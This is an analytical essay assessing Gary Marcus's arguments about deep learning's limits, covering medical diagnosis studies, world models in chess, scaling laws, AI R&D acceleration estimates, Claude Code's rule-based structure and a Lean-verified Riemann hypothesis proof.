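Marcus's own example was medical, so later tests of AI in medicine offer one possible answer. In a study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the records of real emergency-room patients. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024), describes how the researchers picked patients at random at a large Boston hospital and compared the model with doctors at triage, at the first examination by a physician and at admission. The model worked from written records alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real World ER Patients in a New Study*. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for the physicians, as Semafor reported in *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In October 2026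 Microsoft announced a newer system that diagnoses step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

This is impressive medicine but weak evidence about causes. Diagnosis means estimating the probability of a disease from symptoms, as in the 15.4% calculation, and a system can do that extremely well using only correlations. The fever drug test would reveal that limitation, and some real records contain a version of it. If a patient took paracetamol two hours ago, a good diagnostician gives less weight to a normal temperature. But an overall score does not separate those cases from the rest.

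Choosing a treatment depends more directly on causes, because it requires predicting what an intervention will do. Brodeur and colleagues also tested decisions about managing patients, and the model again did better than physicians. But the diseases and drugs were familiar ones, and the results of earlier trials are in the medical literature. In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warned that a model can name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

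### From carrots to chess

The last of the four gaps was knowledge about everyday objects. In 2018 Marcus illustrated it with questions from a review he had written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. One asked whether a polyester shirt could be made into a salad, and another whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and he took this as a sign that answering them required entirely different tools.

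By the summer of 2020, people could type the questions into GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Davis and Marcus published their own commonsense tests of it in August 2020 and a follow-up in June 2022, both listed on Davis's NYU page. Marcus pointed to mistakes he thought no person would make and argued that GPT-3 had no model of the world. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* objected that people don't have a tidy world model either. On this view, human thought is a mess of habits that approximates a world model when it works well, so silly mistakes show that a system approximates one poorly, not that it is the wrong kind of system.

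By 2025 Marcus had shifted from complaining that language models knew too little to complaining that they did not put their knowledge together. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* he granted that they have a lot of knowledge, in some ways far more than most people. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen in chess can jump over a knight, it correctly explained that she cannot, but in a game that a reader sent him, it tried to make that move. This complaint differs from the one about carrots, but it is a fair development of the 2012 essay, in which the missing ability was "integrating" abstract knowledge.

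### What Marcus means by a world model

Marcus defines a world model as a set of "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of the things in some part of the world. A desert ant has one because it keeps track of its position as it wanders, which lets it head straight home. A video game has one in its data on where each character is and what they are carrying. A reader of a children's story involving a lost wallet builds one that includes the people, the wallet and who is shouting at whom.

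Chess is Marcus's main test, because the rules never change and there are millions of games to learn from. Language models play the opening well, since they can follow games in their training data. By the middle of the game there are far too many possible positions for that, and the models start to make illegal moves. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, got OpenAI's o3 to make an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus also beat xAI's Grok 3 at noughts and crosses, using the letters y and z in place of the usual symbols, and Grok failed to detect his win and kept playing.

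These failures show that the models did not reliably keep track of the board. The models may still have had an internal board, because a faulty one, or one they sometimes failed to use, would produce the same mistakes. People who play blindfold chess also lose track of pieces. o3 and Grok 3 both date from the first half of 2025, so the games are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

Learning a task well only sometimes gives a network a world model, so researchers have to look inside to find out whether it has one. Marcus accepts as solid one result from January 2023, in which a network that played the board game Othello seemed to maintain a full model of the board. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same essay that language models never form proper models of anything. But MIT reported in *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024)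 that a generative model could give nearly perfect driving directions in New York City without having formed an accurate map of it.

More recent work makes it harder to claim that language models keep no records of individuals. Marcus wrote that nobody can point to where a language model stores its information about a given person, but McCoy and colleagues found and changed such a record when they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside a model. That record covered only a single sentence, though, and Marcus expects such records to become unreliable as the number of facts grows and the facts change.

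Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Marcus wants something like a database or a physics engine, with explicit entries for particular things. Language models lack a world model in that sense almost by definition, but whether they need one remains to be shown. Marcus notes that researchers at Google DeepMind use the term for anything that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. He doubts that this is enough for general intelligence, but admits that perhaps any sort of model would count if "state" is read broadly enough. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Yann LeCun and Google are also developing world models, each in a slightly different way, according to Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025).

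The demand that a world model should persist and stay up to date is easier to test, and experiments from 2026 give Marcus some support. In the repair experiments of Chen and colleagues, a model saw only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, and had to use code to retrieve anything older. Some models did noticeably worse when they had to keep track of the evidence this way. Written notes are a persistent record that the model can update, but it keeps them outside its network.

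## Marcus's later claims about scaling and hybrid systems

Between 2018 and 2022 Marcus expanded his 2012 paragraph into a list of objections, then a research programme, and finally a forecast that making neural networks bigger might soon stop improving them. The forecast needs a separate test, because deep learning could improve quickly for years and still lack one of the four abilities, or it could have all four and stall for lack of data.

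### Ten concerns and a possible wall

In January 2018 Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". One concern was that networks do not transfer what they learn to slightly different situations. DeepMind had trained a network to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In a widely shared video, the network seemed to have learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks. But a more efficient successor failed when researchers at a company called Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such networks had no concept of a wall or a paddle.

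Something similar happened with language. Robin Jia and Percy Liang took sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages and added a distracting sentence to each passage. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

In this paper, the wall was mainly a limit on the kinds of problem that deep learning could solve. Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique", and objected only that nobody has infinite data. This left room for scaling to go a long way. But he opened the paper with a remark by François Chollet of Google that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech, which hints at his later claim.

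### The quarrel with LeCun

Later that year Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told *Technology Review* that researchers needed to extend it to reasoning, learning about causes and exploring the world. Marcus posted the interview on Twitter with his own words from 2012. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied angrily. According to Marcus's account in *Nautilus*, LeCun said that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. Marcus answered that he had used deep learning in his own company and that science needs critics.

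LeCun's complaints were about Marcus, not his argument. Marcus said Bengio was "pretty much saying the same thing" as the 2012 essay. Bengio did agree about what the networks of the day lacked, but he opposed the claim that engineers must fill those gaps with explicit symbols. He said in the same interview that he wanted to build on deep learning. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* recalls that in a debate a year after the interview, Bengio denied any need for symbol manipulation.

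Marcus had opponents on that second claim. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for replacing the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on long lists of numbers.

### A plan for robust AI

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) called for "robust" AI, which can apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult. He proposed four ingredients: a hybrid architecture, a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), the ability to reason with that knowledge, and "cognitive models", which are much the same as the world models he later found missing in chess-playing language models.

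His main example was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, it gave their location as "at my mom's house". Both times GPT-2 produced the right kind of answer, a number or a place, but did not keep track of the facts.

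Marcus was arguing against "The Bitter Lesson," an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton had written that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed domains, such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. That was a fair point in 2020, since no general method had yet done well on open-ended questions.

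The paper also contains Marcus's boldest prediction, that AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2" unless they reason over detailed, structured models of the world. No leading model of 2026 resembles GPT-2 in any ordinary sense. Either these systems have acquired some kind of structured internal model, or the prediction was wrong. Researchers have found symbol-like mechanisms inside networks, so the first explanation is at least partly right, but the networks developed those mechanisms in training, without the redesign that Marcus thought necessary.

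### A forecast about the pace of progress

By 2022 many AI companies were relying on scaling. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had described "scaling laws", regular relationships between the size of a training effort and how well the resulting model predicts text. Such a law typically has the form

loss = a × C^(−b)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word, C is the amount of computing power used in training, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, for example, doubling C would multiply the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97. The next doubling would do the same, so each further improvement of 3% would cost twice as much as the one before.

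Marcus attacked the argument from these laws in his 2022 *Nautilus* essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that they are observations, not laws of nature, so they might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so a lower loss need not bring the abilities that matter. Both points are sound. He added that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research at DeepMind and elsewhere in which models bigger than GPT-3 began to falter on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

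Under a scaling law, returns diminish from the start because each gain takes more resources than the last. For his claim to add anything, Marcus had to mean that the curve would flatten sooner than the law predicts, or that a lower loss would stop making models more useful. Neither follows from the 2012 essay, because the ladder he described there could keep getting longer for a very long time, whereas in 2022 he suggested that it was about to stop growing.

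The same essay includes some direct evidence for symbolic methods. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. But this was one game, and the winner was not a hybrid.

LeCun and his colleague Jacob Browning warned that year against treating deep learning's current problems as permanent limits, since it had already overcome so many. Marcus replied that past success did not guarantee future success. He cited Minerva, a new model that scored 50% on a hard high-school mathematics exam and struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, as evidence of a persistent weakness. His logic was right, but mathematics turned out to be an unlucky example. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics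 problems.

### The defence of February 2025

In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus argued that events had vindicated the 2022 essay. Even Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he wrote, had accepted that scaling laws were only observations. The newest progress had come from letting models reason for longer before they answered, and Marcus had said that such new techniques would be necessary. Companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars without producing anything that deserved the name GPT-5. Several had models of similar quality and were competing on price, as one would expect if they had all reached the same limit. OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from online sources, still made up facts and reasoned badly about time.

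Marcus conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research might work. He also acknowledged one "huge advance" since the essay, and noted that he had not said in 2022 how many more there would be. This weakens his defence, because a warning about diminishing returns that allows for any number of further advances is hard to refute.

Marcus's best point is about new techniques, but it supports his argument less than he wanted. Training a model to reason at length is still deep learning. Marcus noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model with a "rule-based reward system" that checks some kinds of answer, and he counted this as a success for hybrids. Such rules can check whether an answer is right, but the network still has to learn how to reach it.

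A critic that month made a different objection, based on the examples Marcus had used. In 2020 Marcus published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He then published fifteen that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In February 2025 he found mistakes when he asked ChatGPT to list every US state with its population, area and median income. But he had used the free version, which ran a model from May 2024. The critic put similar questions to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and saw none of the same mistakes.

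This is a strong objection to using particular mistakes as evidence of a permanent limit, but a weaker one to Marcus's complaint about reliability, since each new model also made new mistakes. The critic agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well and that scaling would eventually stop producing improvements, but thought this clearly had not happened yet.

### Faster progress and unfinished work

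The best later evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR found no strong diminishing returns (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

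The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even the lowest estimate shows a slight speed-up, whereas a forecast of diminishing returns implies that progress should have slowed.

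The reasons for the speed-up are kinder to Marcus. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain it, and tentatively credited about 80% of it to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half. He used a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

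If AI tripled a company's research labour by doing the work of extra researchers, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. But the company would then have good reason to triple its research compute, the computing power it uses to try out ideas, and progress would be three times as fast. In either case, the extra speed comes from finding better methods more quickly, not just from training bigger models. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise traced an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

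Marcus's 2022 forecast, which he hedged, looks wrong about deep learning as a whole. The narrower claim that scaling up text prediction would not have been enough without new training methods may well be right, but it is hard to test because companies improved their methods and scaled up their models at the same time.

How good models are is a separate question from how fast they improve. To measure it, Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65% in October 2026. The next month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None met the standard on any task. The models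 tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

METR's and Hong's findings are compatible, and together they fit Marcus's view that AI systems do best where answers are easy to check. Much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. But low scores now are not evidence that AI has reached a limit. In July 2026 The Decoder reported that AI agents could complete 16% of a set of freelance jobs to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier.

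### Claude Code and the meaning of "hybrid"

Marcus's second claim to vindication rests on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. The title of his April 2026 piece, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, refers to it. Claude Code's leaked source code included a central file of 3,167 lines, written largely as IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. Marcus saw this as classical symbolic AI and wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

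The leak shows that Claude Code contains hand-written rules, but not how much they contribute to its success. Marcus made no comparisons that would help answer this. He could have asked how well the same language model writes software with only a minimal program around it, or how well an older model does inside the full Claude Code. His explanation would be supported if the older model did nearly as well there as the new one. If the new model did well with hardly any rules, the success would be mostly due to the network.

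Counting IF-THEN rules as the symbolic half of a hybrid also makes the definition of a hybrid too broad. Marcus wrote in 2018 that every line of computer code describes operations over variables. By that standard, the program that trained the Toronto network in 2012 was symbolic too, so deep learning's most famous success was a hybrid. Nobody had doubted the value of hybrids in that sense.

Marcus had a stronger case when he said that a model that runs code relies on symbolic software for an important part of the work. When a language model writes a program and runs it, the computer calculates the exact result, so the network does not have to predict it.

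Marcus also broadened the term "hybrid" in his 2022 reply to LeCun and Browning. They had suggested that a network might learn to manipulate symbols, and he answered that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." He added that nobody had ever denied that a system might learn symbol manipulation, though in 2001 he had thought it unlikely. He argued that either symbol manipulation is built in or something else is built in that makes it possible to learn.

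That is a reasonable view of minds, but it makes the case for hybrids almost impossible to refute, because a network then counts as a hybrid whether engineers add the symbols or the network develops them in training. Bengio and LeCun could accept the second kind of hybrid without giving up any of their beliefs about learning.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Roughly, it says that

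number of primes up to n = ∫₂ⁿ dx / ln x + error

where the error never grows much faster than √n. Up to a million, for example, the integral gives about 78,627, while the true number of primes is 78,498. The gap of 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. They wrote it in Lean, a proof-checking language, and it is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the maintainers of Lean and its library have verified it.

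Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work over a period of months. He and Claude had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written in Lean over many years. Few other fields have anything like these tools, so Marcus doubted that the achievement would carry over to medicine or business. He compared it to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. (Marcus has also called for tighter regulation of AI and doubts that its profits justify the investment, but neither view bears on what networks can do.)

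By his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge was already combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. But he also wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the proof needed a long chain of transformations, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be, a choice that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. In any case, Alpöge's part in the work is not evidence for hybrid systems, because a mathematician is not symbolic software.

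Lean is symbolic software, so it is the better test of Marcus's theory. The natural reply is that the network wrote the proof and Lean only checked it. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it does not come up with a strategy for proving a famous conjecture. Using a tool also doesn't change how the network reasons, just as a mathematician doesn't start to think differently when a colleague checks her work.

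This reply is right about where the ideas came from, but it passes over how a checker can help during the work. If Claude tried a step, learned from Lean that it was wrong and tried again thousands of times, then Lean made it possible to search much further than an unchecked network could without going astray. Aaronson noted that none of the AI proofs with Lean certificates had needed a retraction so far, while several without them had. That suggests that networks alone still make mistakes in long proofs. (People do too, and Lean also stops bad proofs before anyone publishes them.)

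The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software. Marcus's doubts about fields without a reliable checker are more convincing, given METR's and Epoch AI's findings.

### Comparisons with and without tools

Whether Claude's Riemann proof counts as a success for "deep learning alone" depends on what the phrase means. In the narrowest sense, a network must answer without any outside software. The 2025 Olympiad results meet that standard, at least during the exam, but the proof does not. In a looser sense, the network may use ordinary software as long as it decides when to use it and what to do with the result. The proof may meet this standard, although the network still depends on tools that people made. The narrow sense is suited to claims about what networks can do by themselves,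 and the looser one to claims about whether engineers must redesign AI around symbols.

In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model behind an earlier set of mathematical results from OpenAI wrote each proof in one go and had Lean check it afterwards, or went back and forth with Lean. He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often the model failed. Without that information, he wrote, it was unclear whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify.

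Researchers could test how much a model's ability depends on Lean. They would give one model a set of new problems under three conditions: with no access to Lean, with Lean only as a final check, and with Lean available throughout. The model would have the same computing budget each time, and experts would grade all the proofs. If it found the main ideas without Lean but made more small errors, Lean would be serving as a safeguard. If it could solve almost nothing without Lean's feedback, Marcus would have good evidence that the ability belonged to the combination of the two.

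That experiment would not cover training, where feedback from Lean or a similar checker may have produced much of the model's mathematical ability. To test that, a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with rewards from symbolic checkers and one without, and compare them on problems that neither had seen. This would be far more expensive, but it would come closest to settling whether deep learning can acquire mathematical reasoning without symbolic help, or can only retain it after being trained with that help.
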